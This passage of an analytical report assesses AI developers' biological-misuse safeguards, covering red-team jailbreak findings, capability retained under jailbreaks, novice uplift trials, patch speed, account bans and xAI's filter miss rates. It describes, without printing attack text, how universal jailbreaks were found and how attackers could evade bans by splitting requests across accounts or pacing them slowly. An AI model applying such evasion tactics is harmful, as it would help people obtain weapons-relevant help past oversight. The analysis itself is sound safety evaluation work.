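Converting attempts into hours doesn't make the results much easier to compare, because the answer depends on how long each attempt took. Gray Swan's participants succeeded about once in 102 attempts, which is one success every 1.7 hours at one minute per attempt, or every 17 hours at ten minutes. The 19 biologists' rate was one report every 8.2 hours, so Gray Swan's participants could have been much faster or much slower. A Gray Swan success and a biologist's report also did not have to meet the same standard.

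A common scale for jailbreak severity would solve part of the problem, but developers would still need to report effort consistently. Anthropic published an early draft of a severity framework in 2026, along with details of its cybersecurity safeguards.

### Inside access and limited time

The government testers had advantages that ordinary attackers lack. OpenAI gave AISI prototypes of its safeguards, versions of the model with some guardrails removed, its internal policy on biological misuse, and the reasoning of its monitor models. It also switched off account bans. Anthropic provided models at every level of protection from none to full, documents on the safeguards' design and known weaknesses, and direct access to classifier scores.

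Classifier scores are especially valuable because they show a tester whether a blocked request came close to getting through, while a real attacker usually learns only that it was blocked. A tester who also has an unprotected model can compare answers to see how much detail has been lost. Outsiders would therefore have a harder time finding the same jailbreaks than AISI did, which is OpenAI's main point about AISI's successes.

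Under Anthropic's policy, red-teaming should show that people with "realistic access levels and resources" are highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently. A universal jailbreak found with inside information does not by itself show that the safeguards fail this standard. Developers still have good reason to use stronger testers, because a few weeks of work with privileged access may substitute for a much longer search by outsiders.

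Limited testing time, by contrast, can make safeguards look stronger than they are. The 19 biologists averaged 20 hours each, and FAR.AI spent 40 hours on ChatGPT agent. The four winners of Anthropic's February 2025 challenge each needed at least 33 hours. They were attacking a different system, but their experience suggests that many of the contractors stopped before a skilled attacker might succeed. A released product also faces far more people than any contracted campaign, and they can keep trying for as long as it is available.

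Given these biases, a long, well-informed search that found nothing would be strong evidence of robustness, but AISI's searches did find universal jailbreaks. Only FAR.AI's searches found no complete, high-quality jailbreak, and they were short.

OpenAI also says that developing the GPT-5 jailbreak that got through every layer would have set off numerous flags and eventually led to a ban. This is a fair point about the person who develops the jailbreak, but someone who copies the finished method may set off few flags or none if the method really gets past every layer. The flags help against copiers only if they stop the original attacker before the method spreads.

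### Finding and patching

In most of the campaigns, testers found vulnerabilities, and the developer fixed them and reported the fixes, so the system at launch differed somewhat from the one tested. A list of fixes shows that the developer looked for problems and responded to them, but it does not show how hard it would be to find another vulnerability. The seven patched attacks that AISI found may have been nearly all there were to find, or AISI may have been able to keep finding more at the same rate.

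Teran reviewed the ChatGPT Agent system card in *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative's biosecurity programme. Teran praised the card's "extensive external red teaming" as valuable transparency but still listed the system's robustness to jailbreaking as an open question.

Developers could make it easier to judge whether patches work by publishing figures such as the time needed to find each attack. If AISI's first attack took two hours to find and its seventh took 60, the patches were probably making the system much harder to break. If every attack took about ten hours, the patches were fixing individual vulnerabilities without doing much to protect the rest of the system.

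Another is the overlap between teams. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. If two teams attack the same version separately and find n₁ and n₂ holes, with m in common, the estimated total is

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m.

The overlap between two red teams' findings can be used to estimate the total number of holes in a safeguard. If one team found seven holes and the other six, with five in common, the estimated total is about eight, and together they have already found eight. With only one in common, the estimate is 42, and about 30 are still undiscovered. The method tends to underestimate the total because both teams find the easy holes first. It would still be more informative than a count of patches, and OpenAI might have been able to use it, since it had several teams attacking the same products.

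The developers reply that repairs have benefits beyond the vulnerability being fixed. Anthropic expects robustness to increase as it fixes jailbreaks, because it has found that defending against one category can also protect against entirely new ones. OpenAI used the universal jailbreaks that AISI found in its monitors to improve those monitors and measure the improvement. After one discovery, Anthropic restructured its safeguards to address more than a single attack.

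OpenAI also reports AISI's view that the full moderation system became substantially stronger during the collaboration. Towards the end, universal attacks required sophisticated techniques, and developing them set off many flags. This answers the criticism more directly because it describes how the difficulty changed. But it doesn't include the hours needed to develop the attacks, and the final attacks still worked. It supports the claim that patching helped, but it doesn't show that the remaining difficulty was high enough.

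### Expert time to a universal jailbreak

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known attack that worked across biological misuse requests on the earlier system, while the later one took an expert more than seven hours and required developing a new universal jailbreak. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer.

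This is the best public evidence that biological safeguards improved during the period. AISI attributes the improvement to additional safeguards, including better safety training and real-time monitoring, and to companies working harder to find and fix universal jailbreaks. However, it found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested.

The roughly 40-fold difference between the two times is less reliable, because the ten minutes were spent finding and using a method that someone else had already invented, while the seven hours included inventing a new one. The difference still matters for an attacker, who can also use public methods. But one new public jailbreak for the later system could cut its time to minutes until the developer patched it.

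The comparison also appears to use one attack on each system. If we treat both times as single draws from a process with a constant success rate, the 95% interval for the true ratio runs from about 1 to 1,600. The constant-rate assumption is crude. AISI's wider experience supports the direction of the change, but its size is very uncertain.

AISI did not name the two systems or say that they came from the same developer. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* described the increase as one "between model generations", which could give the impression that safeguards in general had improved 40-fold. AISI's other results show that differences between companies are also large. Davies, in the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, gave some approximate times from AISI's red team:

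| Comparison | Harder target | Easier target |
|---|---|---|
| Two recent models from different companies | 5 hours | 30 minutes |
| One model, biological misuse against other harmful requests | 5 hours | 10 minutes |

A tenfold gap between companies could account for a good part of a 40-fold gap between two unnamed systems. Safeguards also vary in strength between topics, so a model can have strong biological safeguards while people online easily get it to produce other harmful content.

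AISI found little sign that greater capability alone makes models harder to jailbreak. In data from a competition on many kinds of misuse that it ran with Gray Swan, scores on a science benchmark explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. How much a company invests in safeguards seems to matter more. The time needed to jailbreak one model is therefore a poor predictor of the time needed for its successor, unless the developer has kept up the same protections.

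Davies called attack time a "pretty rough metric" and said the team was working on better ones. It measures how long a system takes to break, not what the attacker gains. AISI notes that compliance with harmful requests does not show whether the answers are accurate or whether a novice could use them. Davies also expected attackers to keep developing more sophisticated methods as defences improve, so a time measured with one year's techniques may not hold the next year.

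In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. When software does much of the search for jailbreaks, hours of expert work no longer fully measure how difficult an attack is. A useful measure would also include the computing power used and the number of queries and flags the search generates.

AISI developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours in 2026, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. It worked on every malicious request that OpenAI supplied, all of which concerned cyberattacks rather than biology. The time may reflect a large improvement in protection against cyber misuse, since the non-biological requests in Davies's comparison had taken about ten minutes. Its closeness to the seven hours for biology in 2025 is therefore not evidence that safeguards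 had stopped improving.

OpenAI updated the safeguards several times after AISI's discovery. AISI could not check how well the final safeguards worked because the version it received had a configuration problem. The six-hour figure therefore applies to the safeguards before those updates.

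## How much a successful jailbreak helps a novice

Red teams count how often safeguards fail, but a jailbreak helps a novice only if the answer is correct, detailed and possible to act on with little training. Disguising a request can make the answer worse, so red teams may count two jailbreaks equally even though one yields almost everything an unguarded model would and the other almost nothing.

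*The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how much jailbreaks reduce the usefulness of a model's answers, using questions with known answers, including school mathematics problems. Some attacks caused no reduction, while others caused one of up to 91%. The researchers found no clear correlation between how often an attack worked and how useful the resulting answers were. A developer that ranks jailbreaks by success rate could therefore spend its time fixing those that produce the least useful answers.

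### Detail in the answers

Anthropic used rubric scores to compare the answers that passed in its February 2025 public challenge with those of a helpful-only model.

| Question | Jailbroken answers that passed | Pass mark | Helpful-only answers | Jailbroken as share of helpful-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 | 4 | 6.8 | 62% |
| 2 | 4.8 | 4 | 4.4 | 109% |
| 3 | 3.2 | 3 | 4.6 | 70% |
| 4 | 6.2 | 6 | 8.25 | 75% |
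| 5 | 5.1 | 5 | 8.6 | 59% |
| 6 | 6.0 | 4 | 9.6 | 63% |
| 7 | 4.2 | 4 | 6.5 | 65% |
| 8 | 5.0 | 5 | 7.2 | 69% |

Across the whole set, the jailbroken answers had about 69% as much detail as the helpful-only ones. Anthropic took this as a sign that many jailbreaks degrade the model's abilities, but added that much of the gap probably arose because participants moved on as soon as an answer passed.

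The scores strongly support that caveat. On six of the eight questions, the jailbroken average was within 0.2 points of the pass mark. On question 8 it equaled the pass mark, so nearly every passing answer must have scored the minimum. The jailbroken scores therefore mostly reflect where Anthropic set the pass mark. Participants beat it by two points on question 6, where it was low compared with the helpful-only average.

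The comparison on Question 2 is biased in the other direction. The jailbroken average includes only answers that passed, while the helpful-only average also includes weak answers. With a pass mark at 91% of the helpful-only average, the jailbroken answers could easily have the higher average.

These scores therefore don't measure how much detail a patient attacker could extract. They are also weak evidence of correctness, because the rubric comes from a model's own answers without safeguards, so an answer can repeat the model's mistakes and still get full marks.

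### Accuracy under a jailbreak

Benchmarks with known answers measure correctness directly. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on the science benchmark GPQA Diamond under two attacks that had worked against the older classifiers. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under the other. Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The first attack therefore removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing, and the second removed about half.

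Anthropic found the difference between the two attacks concerning because it suggested that attackers could develop methods that preserve more of the model's ability. Later results support this. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* evaluates 28 jailbreaks, most from experienced red-teamers, on five harmless science benchmarks. The table shows average accuracy across the five benchmarks for four of the model configurations tested.

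| Model | No jailbreak | Average under 28 jailbreaks | Average relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 61.2% | 40.8% | 33.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.2% | 57.3% | 18.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 77.6% | 68.4% | 11.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 83.6% | 76.5% | 7.7% |

Jailbreaking reduces performance less in stronger models. A jailbroken Opus 4.6 scored higher than Sonnet 4.5 with no jailbreak, and almost as high as Opus 4.5. The most effective jailbreak lowered Opus 4.6's score by only about 2%, and refining that jailbreak to better evade the classifier did not make the answers worse.

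One reason is that many jailbreaks disguise the text, and weaker models often fail to understand the disguised version. Nikolić and colleagues had found no such advantage for more capable models when they compared three sizes of Llama 3.1, Meta's open model. Both findings may be right, since the attacks differed and even the largest Llama 3.1 is much weaker than Opus 4.6.

When Anthropic launched Opus 4, it counted the lower quality of jailbroken answers as a further reduction in risk, on top of the difficulty of finding a jailbreak. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, a later Anthropic paper, recommends that safety cases not rely on this drop in quality.

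The benchmark results may understate a novice's loss. For each jailbreak, the researchers tried ten ways of asking the question and kept the best score, and a novice with a copied jailbreak would probably choose less well. Most of the 28 jailbreaks also fail against current classifiers. Averaged over all the models, losses were larger on questions that need reasoning (21.8% on GPQA Diamond) than on questions that need recall (12.0% on WMDP's biology questions).

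In a preliminary test of Opus 4.6 as an agent with tools on longer biology tasks, nine jailbreaks reduced its score by 40% on average. This is a reason to expect larger losses on longer tasks, but the researchers adapted these jailbreaks from ones used on single questions, and they think a more sophisticated attacker might preserve more of the model's ability.

### Anthropic's trial with a known jailbreak

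Benchmarks don't measure how well people can use a model's answers. In 2025 Anthropic ran an uplift trial, which measures how much a model improves people's ability to do a harmful task. It recruited 24 people with science or engineering backgrounds but no biology experience, and asked them to write a detailed plan for acquiring an infectious virus. They had up to 16 hours over two or three days.

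Anthropic split the participants into three groups of eight. One group had only internet search, another had a helpful-only model, and the third had a safeguarded model and a tool that applied an expert red-teamer's jailbreak. Biosecurity specialists graded the participants' plans against a rubric.

The jailbreak group did about as well as the internet-only group, and the helpful-only group did significantly better than both. The jailbreak group had an extra day because of early technical problems, so lack of time probably does not explain its result.

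It is tempting to conclude that the jailbreak was useless, but groups of eight are too small to support that. In a standard t-test, two groups of this size differ significantly only if their averages are at least

2.145 × √(2/8) ≈ 1.07

standard deviations apart, where 2.145 is the usual 5% cut-off for samples this small. To have an 80% chance of a significant result, the true effect would have to be about 1.5 standard deviations. With an effect that big, the average jailbreak user would outscore about 93% of the internet-only group. Statisticians conventionally call 0.8 standard deviations a large effect, and a trial of this size would detect it only about three times in ten.

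The gap between the jailbreak group and the helpful-only group is better evidence. It was statistically significant even though the groups were small, so if Anthropic used a test like this one, the measured gap was at least about one standard deviation. Small trials that reach significance tend to exaggerate the true gap, but the jailbroken model was very probably much less useful to a novice than the helpful-only model. This result covers only one jailbreak, and Anthropic warned against assuming that others would have the same effect.

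### OpenAI's quizzes

OpenAI tested what novices could get from ChatGPT agent with its safeguards on, but did not give them a jailbreak. The trial is therefore evidence about unskilled attackers, not people who copy an expert's method.

The participants were contractors with backgrounds in sciences other than biology. They spent at least a day getting used to ChatGPT agent and then took two one-hour quizzes, one on producing abrin, a plant toxin, and the other on producing anthrax. Each quiz had 10 to 15 long-answer questions. Each person took one quiz with search engines and other ordinary resources, and the other with ChatGPT agent available.

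OpenAI published a 95% margin for each average but none for the differences. If two groups are independent and their margins are a and b, the margin for the difference is √(a² + b²). For the abrin quiz, this is √(4.3² + 7.9²), or about 9 points.

| Quiz | Without the agent | With the agent | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abrin | 44.7% ± 4.3 (38 people) | 50.5% ± 7.9 (48 people) | +5.8 (−3 to +15) |
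| Anthrax | 37.8% ± 7.4 (48 people) | 36.9% ± 9.7 (33 people) | −0.9 (−13 to +11) |

Both intervals include zero, but both include gains of more than ten points. The average of the two differences is a gain of about 2.5 points, with an interval from about −5 to +10. Comparing each person's two scores would probably give a narrower interval, because it would remove the effect of differences in ability between people, but OpenAI did not publish that comparison.

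OpenAI designed the study to detect an effect of 0.6 standard deviations, which it called large. It then tested whether the effect was bigger than that. The p-values were 0.95 and 0.99, and OpenAI concluded that the agent did not have a large effect.

The p-values are so close to 1 that they are evidence against a large effect, although a non-significant result in such a test normally means only that the data failed to show one. Testing instead whether the effect was smaller than 0.6 standard deviations would give p-values of about 0.05 for abrin and 0.01 for anthrax, so OpenAI's conclusion is reasonable for anthrax and borderline for abrin. But 0.6 standard deviations is about 13 points on the abrin quiz and 16 on the anthrax quiz, so even if a large effect is ruled out, a gain of five or ten points is still possible.

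Average scores also don't show how much the most successful people benefited. The published margins imply that abrin scores had a standard deviation of roughly 27 points with the agent and 13 without it. If the scores followed a bell curve, about 19% of people with the agent would have scored above 75%, compared with about 1% of those without it. The anthrax scores show no such pattern, so this may be specific to the abrin quiz. Still, a single unusually successful novice could cause the harm, so the top scores would be worth publishing.

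OpenAI later said the trial had "demonstrated" a low risk that users could piece together dangerous information from several harmless-looking answers. That claim is too strong, because the trial only failed to show a benefit in one-hour quizzes, and in OpenAI's own threat model an attacker probes the model for weeks or months.

### What models add without classifiers

A jailbreak can give a novice no more help than the model would provide without safeguards. Trials with the classifiers off therefore give some idea of the most a jailbreak could add, though the models may refuse some requests even then.

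*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest physical-laboratory trial of whether AI helps novices. In it, 153 novices had eight weeks to work through harmless tasks that stand in for the steps of producing a virus. Half had only the internet, and the rest also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

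This null result is also weak evidence of no effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% and 40%, but so few people finished that they estimate the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group got further on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks gave an estimated 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

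The benefit was much clearer on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that access to AI raised novices' accuracy on difficult biology problems from about 5% to over 17%. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy rose to about three and a half times its level without AI.

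Laboratory work requires manual skills that are hard to learn from text, which probably explains part of the difference. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Anthropic's plans and OpenAI's quizzes were written exercises, so a gain in either would probably overstate how much closer a novice was to a working weapon. But all these trials used 2025 models, and current models are considerably stronger.

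Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no indication of difficulty getting past safeguards. This is weak evidence about the safeguards launched in 2025, because only 11% of participants used Claude Opus 4, everyone could switch to another model after a refusal, and the safeguards may not have been meant to block many of the questions. They also criticise earlier uplift studies for having only 8 to 10 participants, a problem shared by Anthropic's study, which had groups of eight.

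### A project with many steps

In the N-step model of Sharma and colleagues, the attacker must succeed at every step, but a partial answer is sometimes enough. The model assigns a 95% chance of success at a step when the answer is as detailed as one from an unguarded AI, and 50% when it has half that detail.

Based on the best participant in their bounty, the attacker has a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step and a 40% chance of a half-detailed one. The chance of succeeding at a step is

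0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.77.

The chance of completing a ten-step project is 0.77^10, or about 7%, compared with 0.95^10, or about 60%, with an unguarded model. (The chance of getting a detailed answer at every step is only about 0.6%, but this calculation does not assume every step needs one.) The relative gap grows quickly with the number of steps. For 50 steps, Sharma and colleagues put the median reduction at about 100,000-fold.

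The model is presented as illustrative, and its results depend heavily on how often a half-detailed answer is assumed to lead to success. Raising that rate from 50% to 80% would make the chance of completing ten steps 31%, while lowering it to 20% would make the chance about 1%. Rubric scores don't show which rate is more accurate, because they count the details in an answer without measuring what a person can do with them.

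The model also assumes only one attempt at each step. If the attacker can make k attempts, each with an independent chance p of success, the chance of getting through the step rises to 1 − (1 − p)^k. But a jailbreak that gets a vague answer to a question may keep getting one, so the last column below assumes that the level of detail at each step stays the same on every attempt.

| Attempts per step | Unguarded model | Jailbreak, new answer each time | Jailbreak, same detail each time |
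|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 7% | 7% |
| 2 | 98% | 58% | 34% |
| 3 | Over 99% | 88% | 60% |

A second attempt at each step raises the chance of completing ten steps from 7% to between 34% and 58%. This shrinks the eightfold reduction from the safeguards to threefold or less.

Real retries are probably much less effective than this. They take time and materials, and they help only if the novice can tell that a step has failed and work out why. Participants in the laboratory trial had unlimited attempts within the eight weeks, and only nine of 153 completed the core sequence. The assumption of 95% success per step with an unguarded model looks far too high for novices in a laboratory, at least with models from mid-2025. A lower success rate reduces the estimated risk both with and without safeguards, so it does not show that the safeguards work better.

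The steps are also probably not independent, because a good jailbreak or a skilled attacker tends to do well at every step. Suppose half of attackers succeed at 95% of steps and the other half at 59%. The average is still 77%, but about 30% of attackers would now complete ten steps, nearly all of them from the first group. A low average chance per step can therefore include a minority of attackers who are likely to complete them all. Conversely, a single step that no answer can solve would stop every attacker.

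The 60% chance of a detailed answer came from Anthropic's first bounty, before the February 2025 challenge. Some newer jailbreaks preserve much more of a strong model's ability. If a jailbreak gave detailed answers at 95% of steps, a novice would have about a 47% chance of completing ten steps with one attempt each, not far below the 60% chance with an unguarded model. Nearly all of the protection would then have to come from making such jailbreaks hard to find and stopping people from using them for long.

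## Speed of repair and account bans

If a jailbreak gives a novice nearly as much help as an unguarded model would, the remaining protection depends on how long the novice can keep using it. A developer can shorten that time by repairing the safeguards or banning the account. Both companies rely on these measures because they concede that someone may find a universal jailbreak after launch. For ASL-3, Anthropic's policy requires the company to show that it will find and fix any compromise "promptly enough" to stop the system from meaningfully increasing an attacker's ability to cause a catastrophe.

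### Retraining on a reported attack

Anthropic's fastest repair method starts with an example of a successful attack. A language model writes many variations on it, and Anthropic retrains the classifier on them, evaluates the new version and deploys it. The variations help the classifier learn the attack technique instead of one wording.

To test repair, Anthropic took about 16,000 prompts from the bounty that Sharma and colleagues ran and split them in two by date. After it retrained the classifier on variations of the earlier attacks, the success rate of the later ones fell from 11% to 0.53%. If the later half contained 8,000 prompts, that is a fall from about 880 successes to about 42.

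Splitting the prompts by date is sensible because a repair has to work on later attacks. But the people who wrote the later prompts had never faced the retrained classifier, and many were presumably still refining ideas they had tried in the first half. The test is therefore good evidence that Anthropic can block a family of attacks it has seen, but much weaker evidence that it can block a new family. Anthropic expects some future attacks to get around this kind of repair entirely.

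This retraining raised false positives on GPQA's biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%, an increase of about a fifth. Anthropic thinks it could reverse the increase by adding more harmless advanced biology to the training data. Without that correction, five repairs with the same proportional effect would raise the rate from 17.9% to about 45%.

### From hours to days

| Stage | Time Anthropic gives |
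|---|---|
| Train a new classifier | 30 to 40 minutes |
| Evaluate it | 1 to 2 hours |
| Complete a fix that only adjusts the classifiers | Often 1 to 10 days |
| Fix a fundamental weakness | Weeks to months |

The first two stages take less than three hours, so computing time does not hold up a repair. Deployment can add days. Anthropic also generally runs a dedicated bug bounty before deploying significant changes to its classifiers, according to its *Risk Report* (February 2026).

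None of these times includes the time it takes to notice the problem, which can be much longer. In April 2026 Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors had obtained an API key that gave them access to several models, including Claude Mythos Preview, which was running without biology classifiers that could block answers. The Next Web reports that Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it, but that Mythos Preview had been accessible for about two weeks. The incident involved a misused key rather than a jailbreak, but an unreported jailbreak would also leave a model exposed until someone noticed it.

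Anthropic thinks a secret jailbreak is unlikely to last, because the attacker would have to find it well before bounty participants, red teams and people who post jailbreaks publicly did. In support of this argument, the bounty averaged more than 100 active participants a month after May 2025. However, *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's August 2026 report, concluded that AISI finds new jailbreaks much better than Anthropic's other channels do, and doubted that AISI is near the limit of what is possible. If one team can do that much better than the bounty, a capable attacker might also find jailbreaks before bounty participants do.

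Offline monitoring could in principle catch a jailbreak that its finder keeps secret. By February 2026 Anthropic had "de-emphasized" it after finding that it produced too little the company could act on. Anthropic therefore depends more on other people finding and reporting the same weakness.

The strongest testers can also find a jailbreak in less time than an ordinary repair takes. CNAS (2026), a US think tank, reports that AISI developed a jailbreak for single-turn conversations with Claude Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer agentic tasks within days.

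OpenAI describes a similar repair process but doesn't say how long it takes. Its team first checks that a reported jailbreak is reproducible and that the safeguards missed it. The team then patches the automated systems, and may also update the policy or retrain the model. Reports come from the bug bounty, social media and production traffic.

### One day in five to ten

In May 2025 Anthropic forecast that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would "generally be available for 1 day out of 5–10, or less". A jailbreak is "publicly known" if a person could readily find it with an internet search. The forecast is the closest thing to a numerical target for safeguards in the 2025 launch documents, so it is a candidate KCI.

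Anthropic gave reasons for the forecast but no calculation. It expected such jailbreaks to be hard to find, and expected to notice and fix them quickly. It also thought few people would look for them, because the classifiers block little that ordinary users want. As long as jailbreaks don't overlap in time, the quantities are related by

share of days = new public jailbreaks per day × days each one remains usable.

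If jailbreaks can work on no more than one day in ten, a new one that lasts ten days could appear about every 100 days, or one that lasts a single day could appear every ten days. A single fundamental weakness that took two months to fix would exceed that limit for the year, since two months is 16% of a year.

Under the forecast, an attacker would have access for an average of 6 to 12 days of a 60-day project. How useful that access is depends on whether the days are scattered or consecutive. The table assumes that jailbreaks appear at regular intervals and that the project starts at a random time.

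| Each jailbreak lasts | Projects with any access, at 1 day in 10 | Average access for those projects | Projects with any access, at 1 day in 5 | Average access for those projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 100% | 6 days | 100% | 12 days |
| 10 days | 69% | 9 days | 100% | 12 days |
| 30 days | 30% | 20 days | 59% | 20 days |

If the days when a jailbreak works are scattered, every attacker gets some help, whereas long safeguard outages may leave most attackers with none but give others weeks of uninterrupted access. The lower percentages also assume that attackers don't choose when to start. An attacker who waits for a public jailbreak before beginning the project will always have one on the first day.

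The other uncertainty is how much a person can learn in a day. A novice who needs 30 answers and already knows all the questions could ask them in one afternoon, and the forecast would offer almost no protection.

Suppose instead that each question comes up only after two days of work on the previous answer. With constant access, the novice would ask the last question after about two months. With one day of access in every five, it would take about five months, and with one day in ten, about ten months. If access came in blocks of ten days every 100 days, the novice could ask five questions per block and would need about 17 months. In these cases the repairs delay the project without stopping it, but the delay gives the developer more time to catch the novice.

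Real projects probably fall somewhere in between, since a novice can ask about likely problems in advance but will not foresee all of them. Anthropic's threat model assumes that sustained advice matters most, and the forecast is reassuring only to the extent that this assumption is true.

### The record since May 2025

According to the February 2026 report, Anthropic was not aware of any publicly known universal jailbreak since the May launch. The companies it pays to monitor private forums and markets had not found one either, although Anthropic could not tell whether none existed or its contractors had failed to get into the right places. There were therefore zero known days with such a jailbreak in about nine months, well within the forecast.

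This result is strong evidence against frequent short outages. If jailbreaks lasting ten days each arrived at random, often enough that one was available one day in five, the chance of seeing none in nine months would be below 1%. At one day in ten, the chance would be about 7%. But if each outage lasted 60 days, still at one day in ten, the chance would be about 64%, so the result is only weak evidence against rare, long outages.

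The jailbreaks that Anthropic learned of privately, from its bounty and outside red teams, "took longer to remediate than we had hoped", and it was still fixing the most recent one. Anthropic did not publish the repair times. The forecast held because nobody made an effective jailbreak public, and slow repairs would have mattered a great deal if someone had. Many of the jailbreaks exploited overlapping weaknesses, so a fix for one may also block other jailbreaks that nobody has found.

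In a footnote to the forecast, Anthropic said that if its output classifiers were down and harmful questions got answers, it would treat that period as similar to one with a universal jailbreak available, "although worse". It expected such periods to be rare. When it reported a clean record in February, its biology classifiers were still off for contractors' chats. About 50,000 people had access without these classifiers, and the setting that disabled blocking also stopped the system from recording what the classifiers would have flagged.

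The forecast concerned jailbreaks that anyone could find online, so this does not contradict it. But those 50,000 people went without the protection for eleven months. According to The Next Web, Anthropic later had a model review the stored transcripts. Staff read the 62 flagged transcripts that came from neither its own teams nor red-teaming exercises, along with a sample of the red-teaming ones. They found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic nevertheless raised its risk assessment in February from "very low" to "low".

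### Banning the people who ask

Repair stops a method of bypassing safeguards from working for anyone, while banning an account can stop one user even if the method still works. OpenAI claims that if harmful help gets past its safeguards, its enforcement will detect this and respond "before the misuse has led to severe harm".

OpenAI tested the process by sending two days of red-team traffic for ChatGPT agent through its enforcement system. The system queued every tester active in that period for high-risk human review, and staff reviewed and banned all of their accounts.

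OpenAI did not report how many testers were active or how long the bans took. Even if all 16 of its contracted biologists were active, a perfect result would be consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 17%. The test also could not show whether reviewers would wrongly ban legitimate biologists, because its traffic came from people trying to get forbidden content.

The test involved red-teamers, who are the easiest users to catch because they send many suspicious requests in a short time and have no reason to protect their accounts. An attacker might send one question every two days, mix it with ordinary coursework, or use several accounts. OpenAI says it considered the vulnerabilities of users with multiple accounts and banned users who return, and that it has measures against returning users, but the published test covers neither vulnerability.

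Splitting requests between accounts could greatly reduce the chance of a review. Suppose a good jailbreak lowers the chance of a flag to 5% per request, and a person reviews an account after two flags. Sending 30 requests from one account has about a 45% chance of triggering a review. If the requests are spread evenly over ten accounts, the chance that any account gets two flags is only about 7%. Linking the accounts brings the chance back to 45%, so recognising the same person across accounts matters as much here as the classifier's accuracy.

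A slow attacker causes a similar problem if old flags expire or the developer deletes the conversations. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes Anthropic's move towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days to detect misuse spread over many requests. Anthropic says it caught several attacks on its customers only by looking across requests. Thirty days of data would still cover only half of a 60-day project at any one time.

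Some evidence of enforcement comes from outside tests. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) includes biological misuse among the seven kinds of activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. These cases show that Anthropic catches some people, but we can't calculate what share it catches without knowing how many it misses.

### Users behind an API

If a company builds a tutoring service on OpenAI's API, thousands of students may reach the model through one account. OpenAI would cut off all of them if it banned the account over one student's requests, but that student could continue if it did nothing.

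With GPT-5, OpenAI introduced an optional, separate identifier for each user. If OpenAI detects malicious use under an identifier, it begins automated and human review and can ban the user by rejecting all future requests with that identifier.

These bans depend on the developer's own checks. If a banned student can open a new account with the tutoring service, the service will probably send a new label, and OpenAI will treat the student as a new user. A malicious developer could also invent labels. OpenAI says it looks for signs that developers are trying to get around its safeguards, and it may require payment or identity details before granting full access.

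Some API customers have "zero data retention" agreements, under which OpenAI does not keep the model's answers. OpenAI still screens those answers for biological and chemical risk and can act when it detects a problem. But if the monitor misses a harmful answer, OpenAI can't catch it later with a better monitor. It also can't search past answers to see who used a newly discovered jailbreak, as Anthropic did with its contractors' transcripts.

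## Figures from xAI and Google DeepMind, and comparison across developers

Banning someone from Claude or ChatGPT does little to prevent misuse if another company's model will answer the same questions. xAI and Google DeepMind also released models with added biological safeguards in 2025. xAI eventually published a few figures on how well its safeguards worked, but Google DeepMind published none.

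### xAI's filters

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card, as Nolan reported in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (2025). xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), dated 20 August, gives Grok 4 a score of 60% or 71% on the text questions of the Virology Capabilities Test, depending on the product, compared with 22% for human experts. Because of these abilities, xAI put filters for biological and chemical weapons on all its products. The filters are AI models that check conversations for a narrow list of topics and return a short refusal when they find one. xAI did not say how often they missed.

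xAI's model card for Grok 4 reports that the model answered at most 1% of harmful requests, even with jailbreaks. But those requests covered crimes of every kind and showed clear criminal intent. xAI later found that it had tested only the English requests, although the set covered six languages.

On the same day, xAI set a numerical condition for release, which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had done. Its *Risk Management Framework* (2025) requires a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 "restricted" queries on an internal biology and chemistry benchmark that SecureBio helped to build. A blog post, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, objected that xAI had not specified whether the limit applies to jailbreak attempts, and noted that xAI had not said whether it met the limit.

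xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), from September, again gave no miss rate for the filters. The first miss rates came in November, with a new input filter, in xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025). The filter missed 3% of plain requests for restricted biology and 0% of those for restricted chemistry. When xAI added prompt injections (text meant to manipulate an AI model that reads it), the miss rates rose to 20% and 12%.

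xAI used its own single-turn prompts, so the test did not cover attackers who spread a request over several messages. It did not describe the injections or publish the number of prompts. If there were 100 biology prompts, the 95% interval around the 20% would run from about 13% to 29%. xAI also did not say how often the filter blocked harmless questions.

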